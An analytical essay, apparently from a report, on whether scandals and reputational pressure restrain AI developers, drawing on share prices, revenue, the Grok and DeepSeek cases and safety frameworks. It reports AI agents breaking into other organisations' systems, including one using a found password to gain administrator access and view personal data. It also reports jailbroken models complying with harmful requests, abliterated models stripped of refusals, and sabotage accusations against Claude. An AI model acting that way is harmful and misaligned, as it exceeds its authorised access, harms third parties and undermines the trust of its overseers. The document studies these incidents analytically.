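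Claims about motives are hard to check, since a manager who dismisses a researcher may not say why, even to colleagues. A claim that managers ignored a warning is easier to check if the insider can name the test, the date and the person who received the warning, because an evaluator with access to the company's records could then look for it.

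## What scandals cost in customers, investors and public trust

Even if an insider can prove that managers ignored a warning, the company will worry only if the story might drive away customers or investors or damage public trust. The companies in the cases so far acted as though they feared such harm, but that doesn't show that scandals usually cause it. The evidence is best for share prices, because investors react within hours and prices are public.

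### How an event study works

A company's shares can fall on the day of a scandal because the whole market fell. An event study estimates how much of the fall was due to the news.

The researcher first measures how the company's shares normally move with the market over an earlier period. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) used 250 trading days, ending 50 days before each event. The researcher then predicts the return the shares would have had around the day of the news, given the market's return, and subtracts that prediction from the actual return. The difference is called the abnormal return.

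Suppose a developer's shares normally move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, and a newspaper exposes a fault on the second of these three days.

| Day | Market | Predicted for the shares | Actual | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | −1% | −1.5% | −1% | +0.5% |
| Day of the news | −2% | −3% | −6% | −3% |
| After the news | +1% | +1.5% | +1% | −0.5% |

The shares fell by 6%, but a fall in the wider market accounts for half of that. If the company was worth $1 trillion, the news cost its shareholders an estimated $30 billion.

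A single result like this is weak evidence, because shares often move by 3% for no obvious reason. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit's sample, the standard deviation of the three-day abnormal return was 4.56%. Researchers therefore average many events, so that unrelated movements mostly cancel out. The method also measures only the effect of news that investors did not expect. If they already expect a company to have scandals, its share price is lower before the next one happens, and that scandal may not move it.

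OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic's began trading only on 19 November 2026, so a study with Muktadir-Al-Mukit's design couldn't include Anthropic until early 2028. The day after its debut, Anthropic's shares fell 12% while the Nasdaq index was down more than 4%, according to Mediafax's *Acțiunile Anthropic, dezvoltatorul Claude, au scăzut cu 12% după debutul spectaculos*. The market's decline would explain the whole fall if the shares normally move three times as much as the index, but only about a third of it if they move one for one. There isn't enough price history yet to tell which is closer.

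### What misconduct costs other companies

Muktadir-Al-Mukit examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct, such as pollution, dangerous working conditions and fraud, at 2,309 companies listed in the United States between 2007 and 2020. On average, the companies' shares returned 0.08 percentage points less than predicted over three days and 0.12 points less over seven. For a company of average size in the sample, that is a loss of $60 million to $90 million. In a quarter of the cases, the shares beat the prediction by at least 1.29 points over the three days.

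Losses were larger when influential outlets reported the news. The table shows three-day returns. The two approximate figures are derived from the study's other averages and sample sizes.

| | Less influential outlets | More influential outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Less severe incident | +0.06% | about −0.12% |
| More severe incident | about −0.08% | −0.18% |

Incidents with influential coverage were associated with larger losses at both levels of severity, which supports the idea that attention itself costs companies money. But major newspapers choose their stories, and the study groups together all incidents above the lowest severity score, so the worst incidents in that group may be the ones those newspapers cover.

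Investors also reacted more strongly to misconduct that was likely to affect the company's finances, and they ignored environmental incidents unless these were severe. They seem to care about harm to the public mainly when the company will have to pay for it. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Union Carbide's shares fell by 31.5%, presumably because investors expected lawsuits as well as disgrace. The average loss from ordinary scandals is therefore a poor guide to what an AI disaster would cost.

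Cyberattacks are a closer comparison to the break-ins of 2026, although most of the companies in these studies were victims, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out the break-ins. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 attacks and reports an average loss of $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Losses were again larger when influential media covered the attack, and a company's first attack cost it more than later ones. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, developers may lose less from each one as they become routine.

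Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, give a reason to doubt such results. They studied attacks on 119 North American companies and found an average loss of 0.89% over three days. By the usual test, chance was very unlikely to produce a loss that large, but the test assumes that the events are independent and that shares are no more volatile than normal around the news. Cyberattacks often hit similar companies, whose shares move together, and the news can make prices less stable.

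If 100 attacks fall into ten groups of ten, and the shares in each group move in step, the study has about ten independent observations instead of 100. Its average is then roughly three times as uncertain as the usual test indicates. When Celeny and colleagues corrected for both problems, the average loss was no longer statistically significant. Cyberattacks may still cause losses, but the data can't rule out chance. Losses remained significant in some categories, averaging 1.3% after data breaches and 5.21% for health companies. The researchers found no clear effect from whether Reuters, Twitter or another source broke the news, though the first outlet to report a story is not always the most influential.

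Muktadir-Al-Mukit's larger study may have the same weakness. The three-day loss it reports is 3.8 times the standard error, which is about what you get by treating all 44,859 news items as independent.

### Five firms and one chatbot

Studies of AI incidents are much smaller. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, reported an average loss of 21.04% after AI incidents at five US financial firms. That is more than 20 times the average loss in the study by Celeny and colleagues. With only five firms, one or two collapses can produce such a figure. The average would be about 21% if three firms lost 2% each and the other two lost 50% each. The firms with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy, so some may have been in trouble for other reasons. These firms were also users of AI, and investors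 in companies that develop it may react differently.

The most famous share fall is also hard to interpret. On 8 February 2023, after reporters noticed that an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8%, erasing about $100 billion in market value. The Nasdaq index fell by about 1.7% the same day, so if Alphabet normally moved in line with it, the abnormal return was about −6%.

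The telescope error alone can't explain Google's $100 billion loss in market value. Investors had another reason to worry, because Microsoft had presented its new Bing chatbot the day before, and Google made most of its money from search. The error may have convinced them that Google was falling behind. Microsoft's own demonstration also contained errors, but its shares didn't fall nearly as much. This suggests that investors were reacting more to Google's weakness against a rival than to its carelessness, although outsiders found Microsoft's errors later and the press gave them less attention.

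Reputational pressure gives a company reason to test its products for longer if it fears looking careless, or to hurry if it fears looking weak. Google released Bard the following month, reportedly over the objections of its own risk assessors. If investors' reaction influenced that decision, it made Google less cautious.

### Did customers leave?

In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to permit all lawful government uses of them, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a national security risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company had warned investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever won in court. Anthropic said customers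 might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The company's revenue shows no sign that customers left in large numbers. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* gave figures for the third quarter and for the year to September, and subtracting one from the other gives the total for the first two quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Change from previous quarter | Main controversy |
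|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | about $4.7 billion | – | Dispute with the Pentagon |
| April to June | about $11.5 billion | about +140% | Export restrictions on two models |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | +47% | Break-ins by its agents |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the Pentagon dispute began. But total revenue can't show how many customers switched to a rival, because new customers may have outnumbered those who left. Some new customers may have chosen Anthropic because they admired its refusal. To measure switching, researchers would need to track whether individual customers spent less on Claude and more on a rival after the dispute than before it.

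Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter of the break-ins, when it added about $5.4 billion of revenue, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. A company that has just more than doubled its sales would probably slow down anyway, and Anthropic has admitted that it had underestimated how much computing power it needed. It might have lost some business because of the break-ins, but it clearly kept growing.

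OpenAI's sales look worse. In October it told investors that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. By the end of November revenue had hardly changed and was almost 20% below OpenAI's target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). During those two months, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and California sued the company.

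The Journal blamed the stall on a lukewarm reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models, which can reduce revenue even as more people use them. It had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, so its own caution may explain some of the shortfall. If customers did move to Claude, they may have done so because of the scandal or because they wanted a better model.

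Grok's case is even harder to assess because its developer is now part of SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June share sale despite reports that Grok had produced sexual images of minors. Investors may have overlooked those reports because they wanted a stake in the rocket business.

### Buyers who fear for themselves

Business customers have more power to punish a developer than individual users do. Two of them, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and $1.6 billion in adjusted operating income in the first half of 2026. A 10% fall in revenue would have wiped out that income if costs had stayed the same.

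If a scandal drove customers away, Anthropic's revenue would fall faster than its costs. Customers mostly pay for what they use and can cut back quickly, while the company has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. This makes even a modest loss of business dangerous and gives the company a strong reason to keep selling.

Business customers worry mostly about problems that could hurt them. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports the consultancy's survey of 820 respondents in the first half of 2026, in which 55% of organisations named managing reliability and false answers as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. The survey covered obstacles to adoption, so it doesn't show whether a buyer would leave a developer whose model helped someone attack a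 third party.

Older evidence on data breaches is consistent with this. Celeny and colleagues cited research in which banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales after a breach. Those companies' customers had reason to fear that criminals had the customers' data. People have less reason to go to the trouble of leaving when their own data and work are safe.

Consumers still matter to a developer that earns most of its money from businesses. Anthropic's prospectus calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home tend to recommend it at work. A scandal that puts off individual users could therefore reduce business sales months later, when the connection would be hard to see.

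### What the public thinks

In April 2026 Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported that public scepticism was growing but AI companies' chief executives were not changing their message. It cited a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, which found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. It also cited a Gallup finding that 22% of Generation Z were excited about AI.

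Both figures describe feelings about AI in general, which is different from trust in the companies that make it. Someone can worry that AI will take their job and still think Anthropic is honest.

People may also keep using AI despite disliking it. A 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina said she felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicted with her ethics. The developer would still have her as a user even though she would count as a critic in a survey.

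The article's evidence that companies don't care is mostly about how their leaders talk. Paul Argenti, a professor who studies corporate reputation, told Axios that the first company to master communication would win. A developer could follow his advice by making better advertisements without making safer models. So neither indifferent nor friendly messaging proves how a company responds to criticism when it builds its products.

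Public hostility has been more costly through politics. Opponents blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. In Missouri, voters removed half of a city council, and a $6 billion project then failed. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) said that AI had arguably helped Democrats sceptical of data centres win November's midterm elections. But people also oppose data centres because of the electricity, water and land they use, so the delays can harm careful developers as much as careless ones.

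### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words in its risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But length is a poor measure of danger, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400. Boston 25 News compared Anthropic's 93 pages of risks with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus. Launching rockets is also risky, so the difference probably reflects how each company chose to describe its risks as much as how many it had.

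Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to avoid oversight. CBS News quoted Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

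Anthropic's warning most relevant to reputational pressure is that an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. The company added that others might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Investors who believe this should see Anthropic's precautions as only partial protection for their money.

One developer's bad news can unsettle the others' shareholders. When the report on OpenAI's missed target came out on 3 December, Anthropic's shares fell by about 3% overnight. But futures on the Nasdaq 100 fell by more than 2% and Nvidia's shares by almost 5%, so most of Anthropic's fall may have reflected a general loss of confidence in AI spending. A commercial disappointment is also a poor guide to how investors would react to a safety accident, since a rival's weak sales may be partly good news for Anthropic.

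Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly in spite of the warnings. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that it sold far more shares than it had originally planned, at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. The price then moved sharply:

| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
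| 24 November, before trading opened | $82 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

*Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) attributed the fall in Anthropic's share price to a wider sell-off in technology shares. Estimates of the company's value before the listing had also followed financial news. Prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, then lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% in a day.

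Late in November several developers accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage certain projects. The company denied this but admitted a different error, according to *Sabotiert Claude bestimmte Projekte?* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose by about 32% in the week to 3 December. They might have risen further without the accusation, but any damage was small compared with the other movements in their price.

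The successful sale doesn't mean investors judged Anthropic to be safe. They may have thought the possible profits justified the risk, or that a catastrophe would ruin their other investments anyway. Index funds, which buy shares to match a market index regardless of the company's conduct, could take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

Shareholders also have little say over what Anthropic does. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes the ownership structure for giving public investors no voice in running the company. They can sell their shares, but they can't vote out managers who are too reckless or too careful. The listing may put more pressure on the company through its founders and staff, who own many of the shares. The seven founders' holdings were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a fall of 0.89%, the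 average in Celeny and colleagues' study, would cost them about $1.3 billion on paper. That gives the founders a reason to prevent scandals, but also to hide any that occur.

### Do warnings of danger work as advertising?

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In spring 2026 he repeated his fear of a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic had unveiled a model so powerful that the company gave only a few partners access. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Customers who hear that a product is dangerously capable also learn that it is very capable, and the company that warns them can present itself as the responsible supplier. The branding commentator andjelicaaa argued that Anthropic has always competed on trust, and that customers will pay extra for it.

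Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he has his own reasons for making the charge. A warning can also be sincere and good for sales, and we can't tell whether it's true just from knowing that it helps a company.

Anthropic's prospectus provides a partial test of whether talk of extinction is mainly a sales technique. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that the company would now have to describe the danger to the Securities and Exchange Commission. US law makes companies liable for misleading investors in such a document, which discourages both exaggeration and omission. If the talk were mainly a sales technique, one might expect the company to use it heavily when asking for more than $80 billion. But thezvi found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger quite a lot, to make Anthropic sound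 as much like a normal company as possible.

That counts against the charge, but only where investors are concerned. Anthropic also courts businesses choosing a chatbot, and Boston 25 News noted that it does so by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. Even these businesses may not want safeguards to interrupt their work. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was promoting new models whose safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. If the safeguards had become more accurate, this was an improvement for everyone, but Anthropic was using fewer interruptions as a selling point while OpenAI was limiting the release of its most powerful model and warning of more incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

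A developer flatters its product when it warns that a model is too good at hacking to release, but it invites lawsuits and awkward questions from customers when it admits that its models broke into other companies and it didn't notice for months. Such admissions are therefore hard to explain as advertising. Once Anthropic's shares have a long enough history, an event study could compare how investors respond to each kind of statement. If the price rose after warnings of dangerous abilities and fell after admissions of lost control, the company would have a financial reason to talk about danger in general while saying less about its own failures.

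## Developers under less scrutiny and the growing number of rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have well-known reputations and large customers to lose. A developer with neither may respond differently when reporters expose its conduct, and its entry into the market may change how the better-known companies behave. Comparing developers is the closest thing to a test of whether scrutiny works less well in a crowded market, but it helps to know first how crowded the market is.

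### How many rivals are there?

The number of rivals depends on how far behind the best model a company can be and still count. The Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, scores models with a system like chess ratings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic led in March 2026 with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. By the usual chess formula, a 22-point lead means Anthropic's model would win about 53% of its comparisons with OpenAI's. A year earlier, the top four models were about 97 points apart. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, enough to win roughly three quarters of the time.

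In March 2026, at least nine companies, four of them Chinese, had a model within 100 points of the leader on the Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. But voters may reward a pleasing style as well as ability, and Stanford HAI cautioned that some companies may have tuned their models to do well on the Arena.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. By May 2026, at least seven companies had released a model that scored within 10 points of the best on that index: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. For scale, OpenAI's best score had risen about 9 points since August 2025.

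Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models but don't seem to be catching up. Their average lag has been four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier analysis by Epoch AI. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Users haven't spread out in the same way. The table shows Similarweb's estimates of worldwide web traffic to AI services, from The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*.

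| Share of web traffic | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini | 5.7% | 24.4% |
| Both together | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| Everyone else | 18.6% | 13.9% |

ChatGPT lost a lot of market share, but Google gained more than ChatGPT lost, so the smaller companies' combined share was lower by the end of the year. It has since recovered a little. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gave the two leaders 81.3% of visits to seven large chatbots in October, with Claude at 11.7%. Momentic is a marketing agency and its sample is narrower, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly.

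Revenue is even more concentrated. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, while every other company that mainly develops models was below $1 billion when last measured. The two leaders count sales through cloud companies differently, which makes Anthropic look larger, but accounting differences could not close the gap between these two and the rest. China's six leading AI firms, some of which also run other large businesses, earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

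A company can also win users without earning much. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, rose from around 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026, according to a Bloomberg finding cited by the fund manager Evli.

There are many more capable developers than there were in 2023, but only a few companies earn most of the money. If companies behave well to protect future profits, the newcomers haven't yet done much to weaken the leaders' reason to be careful. However, the gap between the top companies has narrowed, which makes racing more likely.

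### Grok and the limits of bad press

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had two large scandals over its chatbot Grok, and it handled them very differently. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in replies on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts the same day and apologised on 12 July, blaming an update that had been live for 16 hours. No regulator had forced it to. But the scandal doesn't seem to have cost xAI much, since the US Department of Defense announced a contract with it worth up to $200 million two days after the apology.

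The second scandal began in late December 2025, when X users found that Grok would undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from one week. It found that 53% of the images with people in them showed them in "minimal attire", and that 2% of these people appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images.

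This time the company first dismissed the criticism as media lies, and Musk answered some complaints with laughing emojis, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. X's safety account then blamed users and warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

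Governments responded quickly to the Grok deepfakes. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). On 9 January X limited Grok's image tool on its network to paying users, and on 14 January it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and California's attorney general had announced an investigation.

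Two weeks of terrible publicity therefore had very little effect until regulators got involved. Public and regulatory pressure are hard to separate completely, because the regulators were responding to press reports. But in 2024, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people after about two days, over far less harmful images.

The restrictions also did not fully work. An AI Incident Database entry dated 30 January covers X users who asked Grok to remove the redactions from photographs of women and children in the Epstein files and reportedly got images back. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described a Reuters finding that Grok was still making sexualised images. By then, Ofcom's investigation, opened nine months earlier, had only just reached its decision phase.

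Newspapers and governments on several continents were watching xAI, so having less to lose explains its behaviour better than a lack of attention does. Musk owns the network where most of the images appeared, many of his followers like the idea of a chatbot with few restrictions, and the feature was popular. In early February Fortune (2026) reported that Grok's share of chatbot app use had reached a record 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year before. New users therefore more than replaced any that the scandal drove away.

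Grok's share of web visits later fell, from 3.4% in February to 1.9% in October on the narrower measure. The drop might be a delayed penalty, but Claude's share more than tripled over the same months, so people may simply have preferred a better product.

### DeepSeek and its safety tests

The Chinese developer DeepSeek received more attention than xAI when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Within days, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had blocked none of the 50 harmful requests they gave it, which they had disguised with a standard technique. That September, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that a newer version complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, but Cisco's result was similar.

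DeepSeek published some safety tests of its own that September, in a peer-reviewed paper on R1. It didn't withdraw the model, and it kept publishing weights, including those for V3.2 in December. Its low grades on the AI Safety Index a year after the first tests suggest that the bad results hadn't changed its practices much, though the grades partly reflect how little Chinese companies disclose.

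Regulators had more success on privacy. South Korea's data protection authority had DeepSeek's app suspended from app stores in February 2025, and downloads resumed in April after the company changed its privacy policy. DeepSeek needed the app stores to reach new phone users in Korea, whereas it could ignore a foreign newspaper story about safety with few consequences.

### Companies with no name to lose

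The makers of "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, are a more extreme case. Users want the apps for what critics condemn, so a news story can be free advertising. If an app's name becomes notorious or a store bans it, the maker can switch to another name. In 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that it said had repeatedly evaded its checks to keep advertising such apps after Meta removed the adverts.

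The names of obscure developers rarely reach the public. In the AI Incident Database's update for May to July 2026, 12 entries concern fake sexual images. Ten of the titles describe only the person who made or shared the images, such as a teacher, a student or an extortionist. The other two name Grok, which comes from a famous developer. The full entries may identify more tools, but a reader skimming the titles would not learn of any obscure developer.

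Publicity alone can do little to restrain these developers, so that is left to courts, app stores and payment firms. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which he said had received 200 million visits in six months. In the most serious cases, a court in Britain can order payment providers and advertisers to stop serving a platform, or internet providers to block it. A maker can still come back under a new name, but it has to find a new way to get paid each time.

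The European Union's ban on such tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, and it is too early to know whether the ban works. Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed more AI rules or should first enforce the ones it had, and she treated the European Commission's investigation of Grok as the test. If regulators can't enforce the law against a well-known company, they will struggle to enforce it against developers they can't locate.

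Of the three cases, only the nudify apps clearly fit the idea that a developer is careless because nobody is watching it. xAI and DeepSeek received plenty of attention but had little to fear from it.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers handles every request, so it can add a filter, ban a user, switch the model off or replace it with a safer version. Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers in June 2026.

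A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these controls. Anyone can copy the file, and a copy runs without contacting the developer. If the developer deletes the original after a scandal, the copies still work, and releasing a safer version doesn't replace them. A licence that forbids harmful use only helps if the developer can find the person breaking it and take them to court.

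People can also remove the safety training from open models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, which somebody has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Many are available on Hugging Face. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, said the alteration removes the refusals without adding new abilities. Defenders say altered models help security researchers understand how AI behaves, but Flick thought the possible harm outweighed that benefit.

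Reputational pressure on an open-weight developer has to work before a model is released, because afterwards critics can only make the company more careful about its next one.

The pressure before release may also be weaker, because a developer with a poor reputation can still win customers who run its model on their own computers. A bank that distrusts a Chinese company, for example, can use the company's model this way and keep its data private. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* suggested that this is how Chinese developers get past large Western firms' worries about data.

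Open models, like the copies of GPT-2, limit what anyone else's caution can achieve. If they continue to trail the leading models by six or seven months in cybersecurity, a leading company that holds back a dangerous hacking ability gives the public about that long to patch its systems. The company has to decide whether that time is worth the sales it loses.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

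*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in London, examined the 13 organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six referred in their frameworks to how much risk their models added to what competitors' models already posed.

| Company | How rivals can affect its safeguards | Conditions |
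|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It may lower them if another developer reaches a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower them in a similar situation | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not add meaningfully to the risk |
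| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may relax security if similar public models have weaker security | It gives few details |
| Meta, February 2025 | It counts a model as critical only if a disaster would not happen without that particular model | It doesn't explain how it would judge this |
| Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | They measure what a model adds to tools that are already available | They give few details |

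Meta's threshold probably becomes harder to cross as the market grows. The first company to build a model that can help make a weapon might cross it, but the third probably wouldn't, because a terrorist could use either of the other two models.

The reasoning has some force, because a company that spends heavily to stop a terrorist may protect nobody if he can already get what he needs elsewhere. But Williams and colleagues argued that a company can rarely know this. It would have to measure how capable the rival's model is, and companies struggle to measure even their own models. It would also have to know the rival's safeguards, some of which are secret, and work out whether lowering its own would leave the total risk unchanged.

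That last step fails in several ways. The terrorist may not know about the dangerous model, or may find it hard to switch to. He may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone. Accidents are a simpler case, because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms more people when more people use it, regardless of other chatbots. And if each of ten models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10%.

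Safety standards could slip gradually even if every company had perfect judgement. If ten companies in turn each decide that a 5% increase in total risk is too small to matter, total risk rises by 63%. Standards could also fall suddenly, since one careless company can give all the others permission to relax. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

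A company that used such a clause would also take some legal and reputational risk, because it would have shown that it knew about a danger, protected people from it and then stopped. Williams and colleagues gave no example of a company that had done this, so the clauses may matter less than they appear to. OpenAI's clause is the most careful, since the company would have to tell the public, and critics could then respond.

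### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and made any delay depend partly on having a significant lead over its rivals. It instead promised regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up slowly without setting off an alarm. Others thought Anthropic had broken its best-known promise.

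The new condition is hard to meet in a crowded market. When four companies are within 25 points of each other, none has a significant lead. The arrival of strong rivals can therefore remove a company's duty to wait, even if its own models are just as dangerous as before.

Anthropic's change is the clearest case of a careful developer lowering its commitments because of competitors, and the reason it gave was unrelated to receiving less attention. Reporters covered the change widely, and critics compared the two versions line by line. The case therefore supports the racing explanation much better than the idea that watchers had too many companies to follow. A company might rather blame its rivals than admit that it no longer fears its critics, but Anthropic still had a great deal of goodwill to lose, and in November it announced a delay to its training that no firm promise required.

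### Is each incident getting less attention?

If the people who scrutinize AI developers are running short of time, AI incidents should be increasing faster than coverage of them. The AI Incident Database's annual count rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, so the press would have needed to publish about 55% more stories to give each incident the same attention.

The latest batch looks even larger. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. But Atherton warned that the clusters in the list partly reflect what he had been researching. For example, 15 entries concern Kosovo, where reports of fake videos during the election prompted him to look through local news and then work backwards. Kosovo's share of the list is therefore not a reliable estimate of its share of AI incidents worldwide.

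Only 56 of the 148 entries record an incident from May, June or July. Four have no date, and the rest record earlier incidents, some from as long ago as 2020. Multiplying all 148 entries by four gives 592 incidents a year, while multiplying only the 56 recent ones gives 224. The same list could therefore be used to show a sharp rise or a decline, and neither figure would be right, because the database will keep adding incidents from those months for years.

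None of this measures attention. To measure it, researchers would need to count the articles each incident received, for instance in its first 30 days, and compare incidents of similar severity from different years. I haven't found anyone who has done this. An average over the whole database would mislead, because most entries are about people misusing AI, such as scammers who faked a picture of a missing puppy to get money from its owners, and few reporters will ever cover those. Average attention could fall because the database records more of these cases, even if a break-in by a frontier developer's agents gets more coverage than ever.

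The titles show which developers attract notice. ChatGPT, OpenAI or one of its models appears in 13 of them and Grok in five, which is a lot given Grok's small share of web traffic, although many people use it inside X. No title mentions DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai or Mistral. Their models may cause fewer problems, but it is at least as likely that victims can't tell which open model made a fake video, or that English-language reporters miss incidents in China.

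This fits the prediction that watchers concentrate on a few well-known companies, but it doesn't show that those companies came under less scrutiny as competitors appeared. OpenAI probably had more critics in 2026 than when it had almost no rivals.

### Reasons for newcomers to be careful

Some newcomers need a good reputation more than the leaders do. Williams and colleagues suggested that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" by attracting customers, partners and staff. Epoch AI studied job advertisements from Chinese start-ups and found that Z.ai was hiring mainly to sell to businesses, while Moonshot and MiniMax were hiring mostly for marketing. Z.ai should therefore care more about looking reliable. Yet it still hadn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, so its customers may be asking for other things, such as low prices and data security.

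ByteDance offers better evidence. It has set up an alignment and preparedness team and recruited researchers to study the risks of more capable systems. The company faces deep suspicion in the United States over TikTok, so it has a clear reputational motive, but it may also be worried about its own models or preparing for Chinese rules. Setting up a team costs money, unlike making a statement, but the team hasn't yet had to stop a release.

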